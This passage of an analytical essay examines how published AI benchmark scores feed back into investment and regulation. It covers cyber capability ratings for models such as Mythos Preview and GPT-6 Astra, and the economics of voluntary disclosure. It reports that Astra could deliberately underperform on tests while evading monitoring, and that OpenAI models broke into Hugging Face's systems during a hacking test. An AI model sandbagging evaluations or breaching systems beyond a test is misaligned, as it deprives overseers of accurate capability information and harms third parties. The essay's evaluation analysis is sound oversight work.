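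Customers do respond to capability in some way. Björkegren cites research by Demirer and colleagues that found that the market shares of open and closed models in one marketplace changed with their relative prices and capabilities. After K3 came out, demand rose so quickly that Moonshot ran out of computing capacity and stopped accepting new subscriptions within days. Few customers could have tested the model thoroughly by then, so its scores and the publicity around them probably contributed to the demand, though its price and novelty could also have attracted people.

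OpenRouter customers can easily compare models directly. Borri and colleagues found that the average account used more than five models, and that 70 percent of users bought from at least two providers. Such customers may use high scores to choose which model to try first, then use their own results to decide which one to keep. But OpenRouter handles only about 2 percent of the world's AI use and attracts many software developers. A company that signs a long contract with one provider may have to rely more on published scores.

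In the survey Ganhotra cites, chief information officers said they routinely used outside benchmark scores, which suggests that large buyers pay attention to them. *More than Marketing?* (2024) classified what practitioners said about benchmarks, with 34 entries on outside or industry-standard tests, 33 on tests developed or used internally, and 18 on differences between benchmark results and real-world performance. These counts don't show how much each kind of test influenced purchases, but practitioners evidently had their own tests to compare with the public ones.

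### From one score to the next

Investment completes the loop only if a higher score brings in money, the money pays for better training, and the training raises the next score. k depends on all three steps. Suppose a score one point higher lets a developer buy 2 percent more computing power for training, and each doubling of computing power adds five points to the score. A 2 percent increase is 0.029 of a doubling, so the next score rises by about 0.14 points, and k is about 0.14. If the developer spends only half the extra money on training, k is about 0.07. These numbers are invented to illustrate what researchers would have to measure.

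A score could plausibly affect a developer's value, but this is unproven. The best evidence is the fall in Zhipu's share price, though competition from K3 itself could explain that fall. A cleaner test would use a score that changed while the model stayed the same, as GPT-5's time horizon did when METR revised its tasks.

It is also uncertain how much a higher valuation increases investment. When K3 came out, OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares, so their funding depended on private negotiations that outsiders can't observe. Traders could bet on the companies' future value through contracts on cryptocurrency exchanges. OpenAI's contracts fell 5.0 percent and Anthropic's fell 1.8 percent, but those bets brought the companies no money.

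Within days of releasing K3, Moonshot was reportedly planning to sell shares to the public at a valuation of about $30 billion, roughly 100 times its annual revenue. Investors paying that much would be betting on growth, and K3's scores gave them a reason to expect it. But nobody knows what Moonshot would have been worth with a lower score or none at all. The best evidence for this step comes from credit ratings, where Tang found that companies whose grades improved borrowed more cheaply and invested more.

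Money can almost certainly buy better training, since the research on benchmark practice found that scores rise with computing power. But some of any new money will go elsewhere. Moonshot, for instance, needed more capacity just to serve its existing customers. Scores may also influence what developers train for, so part of the next rise may be specific to the tests. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a review by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues at the European Commission, concludes that benchmarks shape the direction of AI development.

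A high score can also lead to the next one sooner without any new investment. A few days after K3 came out, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which topped the Artificial Analysis index. Training a model takes months, so Anthropic must have started well before it saw K3's results. Some commentators think American developers hold back finished models until a rival catches up, although Taboga found no public evidence of this. If they are right, K3's score led Anthropic to release Opus 5 earlier but didn't make it more capable.

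## Cyber ratings, where a high score can bring restrictions

A developer whose model scores high on a hacking test may have to delay the model, restrict who can use it or spend more on guarding it. If these drawbacks outweigh the benefits of a high score, the loop strength k could be negative. Hacking ratings are the best-documented ratings of a dangerous capability. Hacking skill also has legitimate uses, because software owners can use it to find faults before attackers do.

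### Who tests, and what a high result triggers

Developers test their own models before release and give early access to some outside evaluators, including the testing company Irregular and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for cyber ability.

| Rating | What the model can do | What OpenAI must do |
|---|---|---|
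| High | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets | Add security controls, and safeguards against misuse before release |
| Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack given only a goal | Halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards |

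OpenAI sets the thresholds, runs the tests and judges the results itself. An internal group makes recommendations, and the company's leadership decides. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the 2025 version's High threshold vague and its Critical threshold extremely high.

The European Union's AI Act relies less on scores. It places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The European Commission can also add smaller models to the group, partly based on benchmark results. A low score is therefore unlikely to free the developer of a large model from these duties, although the developer can argue that the model poses no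 systemic risk.

Scores matter more under the voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act, because its signatories define risk levels by what a model can do. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a document on how its practices fit the code and a similar Californian law. The document keeps the Preparedness Framework as the foundation, which gives the company's own thresholds some legal weight.

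### Mythos Preview, held back for nine weeks

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and, because of its hacking ability, restricted it to members of Project Glasswing, who were to use it to secure their software. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes the group as a few major technology companies.

AISI found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6.

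In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. Most of these benchmarks test whether a model can exploit a flaw, and Epoch AI considered the jump in that skill clear.

The evidence on finding flaws was weaker. In April, 21 large organisations had 2.4 times as many serious vulnerabilities on record as in 2025, and in May they had 3.6 times as many. But much of the increase could have come from more searching, because Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for using the model. The maintainers of curl, which is heavily audited, had already used other AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability in curl and raised four false alarms.

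The restriction delayed Anthropic's general sales by nine weeks. On 9 June it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for everyone, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Nobody outside the company knows how much revenue it lost during the delay. The announcement also brought Anthropic a lot of attention. IAPS, a think tank, urged policymakers to treat the model as a national security risk, and the careers charity 80,000 Hours posted an explainer video within days.

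Developers did not apply the same restrictions to models with similar scores. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that AISI found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about as capable as Mythos Preview. Sceptics pointed out that OpenAI had launched GPT-5.5 and no catastrophe had followed. Epoch AI's index put GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead of the trend but clearly behind Mythos Preview, so the two companies may have been judging different levels of ability. They were also free to set different thresholds for restricting a model.

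### Astra, from "Critical" to general release

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for a coming model, Astra. It confirmed the rating on 1 September and released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after the announcement.

In between, OpenAI paused work on Astra that fell short of stricter security controls and let other work continue. The company also paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The new monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it monitored.

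These burdens might have slowed the next model, which would make k negative through a real loss of ability. However, OpenAI was also responding to a break-in by other OpenAI models, which had compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a hacking test. OpenAI links the two-week pause to that incident. It restarted the large run on 28 August. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November and was better at hacking than its predecessor, so any slowdown was small compared with the general pace of progress.

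OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the evidence for the rating. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit known flaws in the part of a browser that runs JavaScript. OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 flaws made public more recently. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. These results make it unlikely that memorized answers explain most of the gain.

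Outside tests also found a large improvement. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the success rate on start-to-finish attacks rose from 27 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59 percent for GPT-6 Astra. On separate tasks using real software and hardware, the success rate on hard tasks rose from 17 to 39 percent, though neither model solved any in the top category.

The rating mostly changed which version of Astra people could use. OpenAI first gave the advanced cyber features to a small group of testers and planned to give more defenders access later. Other customers got a model with stronger safeguards. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its cyber rules, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company acknowledged that these safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including defensive security work, according to Axios' *OpenAI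 to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

OpenAI released Astra despite its Critical rating. The company's *Safety overview* (2026) called Astra the most capable model it had ever broadly deployed. In November, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model for vulnerability research (Riley, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*, 2026). Twelve days later, it launched GPT-6.2 Astra, with lower prices and stricter cyber safeguards (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates*, 2026).

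### The network that was supposed to last longer

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with much better defences than The Last Ones. Unlike earlier networks, it had no weakness deliberately left for models to find. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. AISI published the results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the times and costs.

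| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Twelve successes in a row are unlikely to be luck, since a model that succeeded three-quarters of the time would have only about a 3 percent chance of doing that. But AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The results therefore describe what the models can do without safeguards, and don't show that a customer could do the same with the public version.

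AISI said the results supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both models. The results could not have prompted the restrictions, because OpenAI had already rated, restricted and launched both models. They mainly drew attention. The NCSC told organisations to reassess how well they could withstand an attack, and AISI's chief executive said the institute had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer".

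### The incentive to test weakly

If a high score brings costly duties, a developer can avoid them by testing in a way that draws out less than the model can do. It might allow fewer attempts, less computing power or poorer tools. Mythos Preview's results on The Last Ones show how much this can matter. With a 30 percent chance of success per attempt, a single attempt would fail 70 percent of the time. The chance of at least one success in ten attempts is

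1 − 0.7¹⁰ = 0.97.

A developer that tried once could truthfully report a failure, although an attacker who could afford ten attempts would probably get in.

Outside testers could catch such an error if they had enough time and access. In the summer of 2026, some said they were getting days instead of weeks to study a model before release, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Several testers often had to share one connection with a cap on use, so they could not run large tests before launch. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, said that because companies give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side".

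AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, a few days before its launch. That allowed at most 96 hours, enough for runs of about 15 hours, but a model as slow as GPT-6 Astra could have finished only two typical runs one after the other. If a harder network took a week to solve, even a model able to solve it would have run out of time.

Better tests also cost more. EquiStamp, a testing company, considered building a benchmark from serious flaws that nobody had made public. Its chief executive told Axios that each one could cost $50,000 to $100,000, so 20 would cost $1–2 million. One AI company dismissed the problem and suggested its model could look for new flaws on the open internet, which would mean testing it on other people's systems.

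OpenAI answers the general criticism in its framework, which commits it to measuring the full extent of a model's abilities. If a model might be underperforming on purpose, OpenAI promises to find a way around this or assume a cautiously high level of ability. Its conduct with Astra is better evidence than the promise, because it warned the public and paused some work when it merely could not rule out a Critical rating.

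Neither episode contains evidence that a company deliberately ran weak tests to stay below a threshold, but this would be hard for outsiders to detect. A model could also deliberately score low without its developer's help. OpenAI found that Astra, when pushed to evade monitoring, could do badly on tests on purpose without being caught.

A developer can also keep the high score and change the restrictions that follow from it. The 2025 framework allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, a clause that drew criticism at the time, according to Fortune (2025). Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, just as its models were reaching the top thresholds. The company described the rewrite as part of a general tightening.

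### Danger as an advertisement

Some people suspect the opposite, that companies exaggerate danger because it makes a product sound powerful. Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quotes a critic who complained that outsiders could not evaluate Mythos Preview themselves and accused Anthropic of "planting seeds in the hype garden". Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, responding to a charge of alarmism in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, put the chance that the model's abilities had been overstated at 50/50.

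Companies present hacking skill as a selling point. OpenAI's launch page, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, has a section on cybersecurity capabilities alongside those on office work and pricing. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra with that slogan two days after confirming the model's Critical rating.

But the advertised abilities were largely real. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's abilities were not just hype, and AISI's results support OpenAI's claims about Astra. Anthropic also gave up sales, so any publicity was expensive. It may still have gained overall, but no one has measured how many customers or investors either company won by calling its model dangerous.

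A high hacking score can help sell a model, partly because hacking ability comes from skills that customers want. According to The Decoder, AISI thinks this ability is increasingly a by-product of general improvements in programming and independent work. A company that buys a model to write code may therefore take a high hacking score as a good sign. For the same reason, a developer would find it hard to make a model worse at hacking without making it worse at programming, so restricting access is easier.

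### When the loop raises or lowers the score

Either incentive can be the stronger one in the same rating, depending on how far a model is above the threshold. Suppose each published point above the threshold brings $10 million in sales, and crossing it costs $80 million in delays and safeguards. A developer whose model is three points above would lose $50 million by publishing the full score, so it would do better to test weakly and report a score just below the threshold. The developer would break even at eight points, and at twelve it would gain $40 million by publishing the full score. These figures are invented, but if real incentives are similar, evaluators should be most suspicious of scores just below a threshold.

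The loop is more likely to raise scores if customers want the skill being rated and safeguards let the developer sell the model despite a high score. Astra met both conditions. The loop is more likely to lower scores if a high score stops training or sales for a long time, particularly if the developer controls the test. A long halt could reduce the next model's real ability, but a weak test would lower only the published score, leaving the model more dangerous than its rating suggested.

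If a developer refuses to publish a marketing score, buyers can assume the worst and choose another product. But if it could refuse a test that triggers safety duties, it could escape those duties, and the people at risk from an attack may not be its customers. Requiring the developer's consent before publication might still be reasonable if it could not refuse the test or keep the result from the authority that enforces the duties. The authority could receive the result in confidence. The EU's limit on computing power avoids part of this problem because it applies before anyone has tested the model.

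## Publishing a score only if the rated party agrees

Buyers who assume the worst about a missing score put pressure on every developer to publish. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 that if publishing costs nothing and readers draw the right conclusion from silence, nearly every seller will publish, including those with poor results. A rule requiring the rated party's consent would then change almost nothing.

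Economists call this process unravelling, and Jin, in *Competition and disclosure incentives*, explains it step by step. Suppose that the quality of AI systems is spread evenly from 0 to 100 and that a test measures it exactly. At first, readers assume that a system without a published score is an average one, with a score of 50. Every developer with a score above 50 then gains by publishing. Once they have done so, the remaining systems average 25, so readers lower their estimate to 25. Now the developers with scores between 25 and 50 gain by publishing too, and readers lower their estimate again. After nine revisions, readers assume that an unpublished score is below 0.1.

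Real sellers disclose much less than this. In *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, a survey of the research, Dranove and Jin (2010) begin their discussion of the theory by asking why.

### Where the unravelling stops

One reason is cost. Boyan Jovanovic showed in 1982 that if disclosure costs something, only sellers above a certain quality disclose. Suppose publishing costs a developer as much as losing 10 points would. A developer with a score of 20 is then left with the equivalent of 10 after publishing. If everyone below 20 stays silent, the silent systems also average 10, so this developer gains nothing by publishing. Developers above 20 do publish, and their scores average 60, although the average across all systems is 50.

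Readers may also be unsure whether a score exists. In Ronald Dye's 1985 model, some sellers have no information about their quality and cannot prove that they have none, so sellers with bad information can pass as uninformed. Suppose a quarter of the systems have never taken the test. The developers who do have scores will withhold any below 33. Half of the silent systems are then untested and average 50, and the other half have hidden scores that average about 17, so the silent systems average 33 overall. The published scores average 67.

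Or readers may simply be too trusting. If they go on treating silence as a 50 whatever happens, only developers above 50 publish, and the published average is 75. In general, if publishing is free and readers treat silence as a score of s, the published average is

(100 + s)/2.

| Situation | Scores withheld | Published average (true average 50) |
|---|---|---|
| Free to publish, sceptical readers | Almost none | 50 |
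| Publishing costs 10 points | Below 20 | 60 |
| A quarter of systems have no score | Below 33 | 67 |
| Readers take silence to mean average | Below 50 | 75 |

Only the trusting readers in the last row are misled, because they overrate the systems with unpublished scores by 25 points. Readers in the two rows above are right about those systems on average, so they can allow for the missing scores.

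An evaluator may prefer that the market not know why a seller hasn't disclosed a score. *Certification Design with Common Values* (2022) models a certifier who charges sellers for its service. The certifier profits most from a design in which only some sellers learn their quality, as in Dye's model, and the market gets partial disclosure. A regulator who wanted to maximize transparency would choose a less precise test that more sellers took.

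### Do readers punish silence?

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the theory in a laboratory game. A sender had private information and chose whether to reveal it to a receiver, who then had to act with or without it. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. They withheld more when they expected receivers to be lenient, and on average their expectations were accurate. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not sceptical enough about withheld information. Someone choosing an AI system seldom gets that feedback, because a score the developer withheld usually stays unknown.

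Los Angeles County offers evidence from a real market. In January 1998, the county began to give each restaurant a grade card at its next inspection, with an A for scores of 90 or more, a B for 80 to 89 and a C for 70 to 79. Some cities in the county required restaurants to display the card, while others let owners choose until those cities also required display. Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, followed 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998 and compared the two arrangements.

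| Estimated effect of the cards | Display required | Display voluntary |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection score | +4.40 points | +3.25 points |
| Revenue of restaurants with an A | +5.7% | +3.3% |

Before hygiene grade cards were introduced, a restaurant's revenue did not vary with its hygiene score. Where display was compulsory, an A became worth nearly $15,000 a year to an average restaurant, while a C reduced its revenue by about 1 percent. Publication therefore created a reflexive loop in which customers rewarded high scores and restaurants pursued them.

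The voluntary rule had about three-quarters of the compulsory rule's effect on scores, but most of the voluntary cities switched to compulsory display within the year, and restaurants may have been preparing for that. Jin and Leslie warn against treating the result as strong evidence for or against unravelling. In the voluntary cities, restaurants did about equally well on revenue whether they displayed an A, a B, a C or no card, which suggests that customers did not penalise restaurants for not displaying a card. Jin and Leslie's explanation, which is close to Dye's model, is that news coverage had emphasised the compulsory rule, so diners who saw no card probably assumed that the inspector had not come yet.

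It is less certain that the food became safer. The raw average score rose from about 75 to 90, but changes in the scoring rules account for roughly ten points of that, which is why Jin and Leslie's estimate is only 4.40. Inspectors also seem to have become more generous. After the cards came in, an unusual number of restaurants scored exactly 90, the lowest score that earns an A. *Mandatory Disclosure, Letter-Grade Systems, and Corruption* found signs that inspectors had manipulated scores to improve the grade in up to 4.2 percent of the county's inspections in its sample. Even if inspectors had added five points in each of those inspections, the average would have risen by only about 0.2, so favours at the threshold can't explain the whole increase, though general leniency might explain more of it.

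Jin and Leslie's main evidence that hygiene really improved was a 20 percent fall in hospital admissions for food-related illness. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) overturned that finding using 26 years of hospital records. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California before grading began, and admissions then fell across the region. The original method showed the same "effect" in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading. The paper did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, so there is still good evidence that publication raised the scores, but much less that it improved hygiene.

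A later scheme in Maricopa County, Arizona, is a better test of consent because display was voluntary from the start. In *Incomplete Disclosure*, Bederson, Jin and colleagues found that only 58 percent of inspections there led to a grade appearing online. Restaurants with worse results were generally less likely to agree to display their grades, as the theory predicts, but among restaurants with an A, the best agreed less often than the weaker ones. The researchers think the best restaurants were countersignalling, or showing confidence by not advertising.

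### Health plans that saw their scores first

In the 1990s, American health maintenance organisations (HMOs), insurers that restrict patients to their own network of doctors, had a poor reputation. The National Committee for Quality Assurance (NCQA), an independent non-profit, offered them two voluntary ways to prove their quality. It began accrediting plans in 1991, and from 1996 it also collected nationwide statistics on matters such as cancer screening and childhood vaccination.

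Jin found that 36 percent of HMOs had applied for accreditation by the end of 1998, and that about 30 percent released their statistics in any given year. Cost could partly explain why many didn't seek accreditation, which required a $10,000 fee and $20,000 to $90,000 of preparation. It is a weaker explanation for why plans didn't release their statistics, because the NCQA charged them nothing to take part, although they still had to collect the data.

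The first HMOs to disclose were in the most competitive areas, but by 1998 the proportion that disclosed was smaller in areas with more HMOs. Jin interprets this as some plans using disclosure to stand out from their rivals, which works less well once several rivals have disclosed too. If AI is similar, adding developers to the market won't by itself lead to more published scores.

The plans knew their own results before they decided whether to publish them. McCormick, Himmelstein and colleagues (2002), in *Relationships Between Low Quality-of-Care Scores and HMO’s Subsequent Public Disclosure*, tracked whether plans kept publishing from one year to the next. Of the 329 plans that published in 1997, 161 withdrew in 1998. Of the 292 that published in 1998, 67 withdrew in 1999. The odds of withdrawal were 3.6 times as high for plans in the lowest third on quality as for those in the highest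 third in 1998, and 5.7 times as high in 1999. The true link may be even stronger, because the researchers had to judge each plan by its previous year's results, and a weak plan that had since improved would probably have kept publishing.

Withdrawals like these can raise the published average by several points. In 1997, an average of 74.7 percent of 13-year-olds in the best third of plans had all their vaccinations, compared with 32.4 percent in the worst third. The two groups together averaged 53.6 percent. If 60 percent of the worst plans and 30 percent of the best had withdrawn, roughly the pattern in the study, the published average would have been 59.3 percent with no change in the number of children vaccinated.

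The NCQA also held ratings that it never published, so Jin and Sorensen (2005), in *Information and Consumer Choice*, could compare how people's choices of plan related to published and unpublished ratings. A good plan may attract members through its reputation alone, but that should happen whether or not its rating is public. They found that publication had its own influence, especially on people choosing a plan for the first time, but changed only a very small fraction of decisions. A similar archive of unpublished AI scores would help researchers estimate the loop strength k.

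### Choosing among many ratings

Unlike health plans, which faced one main evaluator, business schools can choose among many rankings and advertise the favorable ones. *Strategic Disclosure* (Luca and Smith, 2014) examined the websites of 240 American business schools in 2012 and found that 65 percent mentioned at least one ranking. The table shows how much more likely schools outside the U.S. News top ten were than those in it to mention a ranking from one of five major publications.

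| Place in the U.S. News ranking | Difference from the top ten |
|---|---|
| 11–25 | +11 points (could be chance) |
| 26–50 | +66 points |
| 51–75 | more than +56 points |
| 76–116, or unranked | just over +30 points |

The top schools said least, perhaps because everyone already knew how good they were. The others were selective about the evidence they gave. None of the top 50 mentioned being on the Princeton Review's unordered list of good business schools, but 30 percent of unranked schools did. Of the schools that mentioned rankings, 72 percent left out details that might have helped a reader. For example, a school that ranked 20th might call itself "top 20", or quote an old ranking without the current one.

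Applicants could look these rankings up, so the schools controlled only what they advertised. Even so, being missing from a ranking may do little harm. Ethier (2026), in *In The Rankings Game, B-Schools Can 'Lose by Gaining'*, reports a study by Chris Moos of Oxford of 64 business schools between 2014 and 2018. Moos measured applicants' interest by how many admissions test scores they sent each programme. Programmes could be missing from as many as three rankings and still attract strong interest if they did well in others. Those that appeared in no MBA ranking, and relied on accreditation or their university's general standing, attracted less interest. Moos looked for combinations of factors that go with high or low interest, so the study can't prove that applicants ignored the gaps. But it fits the laboratory result that people don't always treat nondisclosure as bad news.

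### The scores AI developers announce

AI developers have even more tests to choose from, and no common list of which ones they should report. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered about 102,000 published results covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. The collection has results for 49,865 of the nearly 3.7 million possible pairs of model and benchmark, or 1.4 percent. Most of the gaps must be innocent, since nobody would run every old model on every new test, but they make it easy for a developer to hide a bad result. Dye's condition holds almost everywhere, because a reader who sees no score usually can't tell whether one exists.

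A developer can make an average system look strong by announcing only its best results, even if every number is accurate. Suppose it runs 20 benchmarks, and its rank among its rivals is spread evenly from bottom to top. If it announces only the ten best results, it will appear to beat about 75 percent of its rivals on average, though the average across all 20 is 50 percent. This is the same calculation as the one for trusting readers, with tests in place of developers.

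Outside evaluators can fill some of the gaps without the developer's consent, and most of the results in the collection seem to come from them. But for 98.2 percent of the pairs, only one party had reported a score, so readers had nothing to compare it with. Only the developer had reported a score for 15.1 percent of pairs in tests of agents and 12.5 percent in tests of general ability, compared with 0.8 percent in safety tests. When different organisations reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the study's 5 percent threshold in 94 of 181 cases. Reuel and colleagues could not count withheld scores, so their work shows how easily developers could select results, but not how often they do.

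Hardware companies can choose whether to enter MLPerf, a set of speed tests for the chips and servers that run AI, organised by the industry group MLCommons. The tests don't measure what an AI system can do, but their rules are stricter than any that govern a model launch. Companies that submit results for review may not publish them before MLCommons' official date. Under the *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines*, anyone who uses the tests without submitting to a review must label the result as unverified. Interest is high, and MLCommons counted 95 different systems in the sixth version of its training tests in 2026.

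Companies still choose which tests to enter and which results to emphasise. In that round, Nvidia's platform was the only one with results on all seven tests, and it was the fastest on each, according to NVIDIA's *Fastest, Largest, Strongest*. Some rivals may have skipped tests because they lacked the time or the engineers, and others because they expected to lose. If they skipped the tests on which they were slowest, the published results understate Nvidia's lead. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* (2026) reported that Nvidia, AMD and Intel used different set-ups and models in another set of MLPerf tests that spring, and that each presented the figures that suited it.

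MLPerf does have one advantage over the typical model launch because everyone knows the list of tests. A reader can see that a company entered four out of seven and ask about the other three. If AI developers agreed on even a short list of benchmarks, a missing score would be much more informative.

### What consent does to the loop

Requiring the developer's consent was supposed to weaken the reflexive loop, but whether it does depends on the readers. If readers are sceptical, they treat a missing score as a low one, so nearly every developer publishes and the loop works as before. If readers are trusting, requiring consent may make things worse.

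In the linear model from the first section, suppose k is 0.3, the reference level is 50, and abilities are again spread evenly from 0 to 100. If all scores are public, a system at 20 loses 9 points in the next round, because its low score drives away money and customers, and one at 80 gains 9. Ignoring the ends of the scale, gains and losses cancel out across all systems. Now suppose developers can refuse publication and readers treat silence as a 50. Systems below 50 keep their scores hidden and lose nothing. The half that publish average 75, so they gain an average of 7.5 points each. The average for all systems therefore rises by 3.75 points, because requiring consent removes the losses but keeps the gains. The rise would be smaller if investors had a fixed sum to divide.

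The argument for requiring consent is that publishing a low score can harm a developer and lead to more low scores. A developer that enters the field late will probably score low at first. If that score deters investors, it can help cause the next low score, as in Manso's model of credit ratings. Letting the newcomer wait could leave the market with another capable competitor. If publication is mandatory, a developer that expects an embarrassing score may also rush out a version tuned to the test.

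Requiring consent to publish can also make companies more willing to be tested. Just over half of the health plans that withdrew from publication kept sending their figures to the NCQA, which could still check them. If they had been required to publish, some would probably have sent nothing. The same applies to AI evaluators who need a developer's cooperation to test an unreleased model, and private testing is one reason developers use Arena. An evaluator with the full set of scores could publish the true average, or the number of systems scoring below some level, without naming anyone who objected.

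Protecting developers with low scores partly conflicts with informing readers. If the evaluator publishes a list of everyone it has tested, readers will again take an unpublished score as a bad sign, and the pressure to publish will return. If it keeps the list secret, the protection holds, but only because readers can't tell a developer with a bad score from one that never took the test.

### Agreeing before the result is known

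An evaluator could instead ask for consent before the test and publish the score whatever it is. The NCQA did this with accreditation. A health plan could choose not to apply, but if it applied, the NCQA published the outcome, even if it was a denial.

Requiring developers to decide whether to publish before they see their score removes the benefit of luck. Suppose every system deserves a 50 and each test result is equally likely to be 10 points too high or too low. If developers choose after seeing the result, they publish the 60s and withhold the 40s, so the published scores average 60. If they must choose beforehand, both kinds appear and the average is 50.

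It still lets developers benefit from what they already know. If each one knows only whether its system is in the better or the worse half, and readers are trusting, the better half will agree and the published average will be 75 again. Something like this may have happened with accreditation. McCormick and colleagues report that the NCQA rejected only 4 percent of applications in 1998. Its standards may have been easy to meet, but weak plans may also have chosen not to apply.

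Prior consent should therefore work best with a hidden test. A developer can run a public benchmark in private as often as it likes and agree to an official test only once it knows how it will score. It can't do this with a hidden test, though its results on similar tests will give it some idea of its score. The agreement would also have to name the exact version of the system and set a date, or the developer could put off the test until a better version was ready.

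AI evaluators have rarely committed to publishing a score before they know the result. *Evaluation Cards* has a field for a link to a preregistration, a public record of a study's plan made before the results are in. That field is empty for all 635 benchmarks, though some evaluators may have preregistered plans that the collection doesn't record. Of the cases here, Arena comes closest. It must publish a score once it starts testing a public model, but developers can test unreleased versions first.

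Developers would need a reason to sign up. Strong developers might do it to show confidence, and customers could insist on it, as large employers could have done with health plans. An evaluator could also publish the names of the developers it invited. Readers still wouldn't know how a developer that refused would have scored, but they would know it had been asked. They can't learn even that from a benchmark missing from a launch announcement.

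## Giving scores only to readers who agree to terms

An evaluator that wants fewer people to react to a score can limit who sees it. With reader opt-in, people get the score only if they agree to terms, such as not sharing it or trading on it.

The main economic argument for a smaller audience comes from research on central banks, whose announcements can move markets more than their information justifies.

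### Why a public number gets extra weight

*Social Value of Public Information* (Morris and Shin, 2002) builds on economist John Maynard Keynes's comparison of investing to a newspaper beauty contest in which the prize goes to whoever comes closest to the average choice. A contestant does best by guessing what the others will pick.

Suppose that investors are judging how capable a new AI model is. They have all seen its published score, and each has also run a private trial. An investor wants to be right, but also wants to be close to the other investors, who may later buy the shares. The best judgement is then

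(1 − r) × expected ability + r × expected average judgement of the others,

where r, between 0 and 1, is how much the investor cares about matching the others. Let α be the precision of the public score and β the precision of a private trial. Precision is 1 divided by the variance of the error, so a more precise number has a smaller typical error.

An investor who cared only about being right would give the public score a weight of α/(α + β), which is 0.50 if the two sources are equally precise. Morris and Shin show that when investors also want to match one another, the weight is

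α/(α + β(1 − r)).

With α = β = 1 and r = 0.5, it is 0.67.

The extra weight builds up in steps. If every investor gave the public score a weight of 0.50, the score would be a better guide than a private trial to what the others think, because they have all seen it. Each investor's best response would then be a weight of 0.625. If everyone did that, the best response would be 0.656, and then 0.664, until the weight settled at 0.667. Investors together rely on the score too much, even though each is behaving rationally.

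Suppose the model's true ability is 60, the published score is 70, and the private trials average 60. Investors who care only about being right would estimate 65 on average, while those who also want to match one another's estimates would estimate 66.7.

Morris and Shin assume that the public number is as likely to be too low as too high, but inflation only makes scores too high. Readers who know the usual size of the inflation can subtract it. In this example, readers who don't would add two-thirds of it to their valuations.

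### Telling only some of the investors

Cornand and Heinemann (2008), in *Optimal Degree of Public Information Dissemination*, argue that a central bank should make its information as precise as possible but sometimes give it to only part of the market. If a share P of investors sees the score, each of them gives it a weight of

α/(α + β(1 − rP)).

With P = 0.5 and the other values as before, this weight is 0.57. The uninformed half gives the score no weight, so the average weight is 0.29, and the average judgement of the model falls from 66.7 to 62.9.

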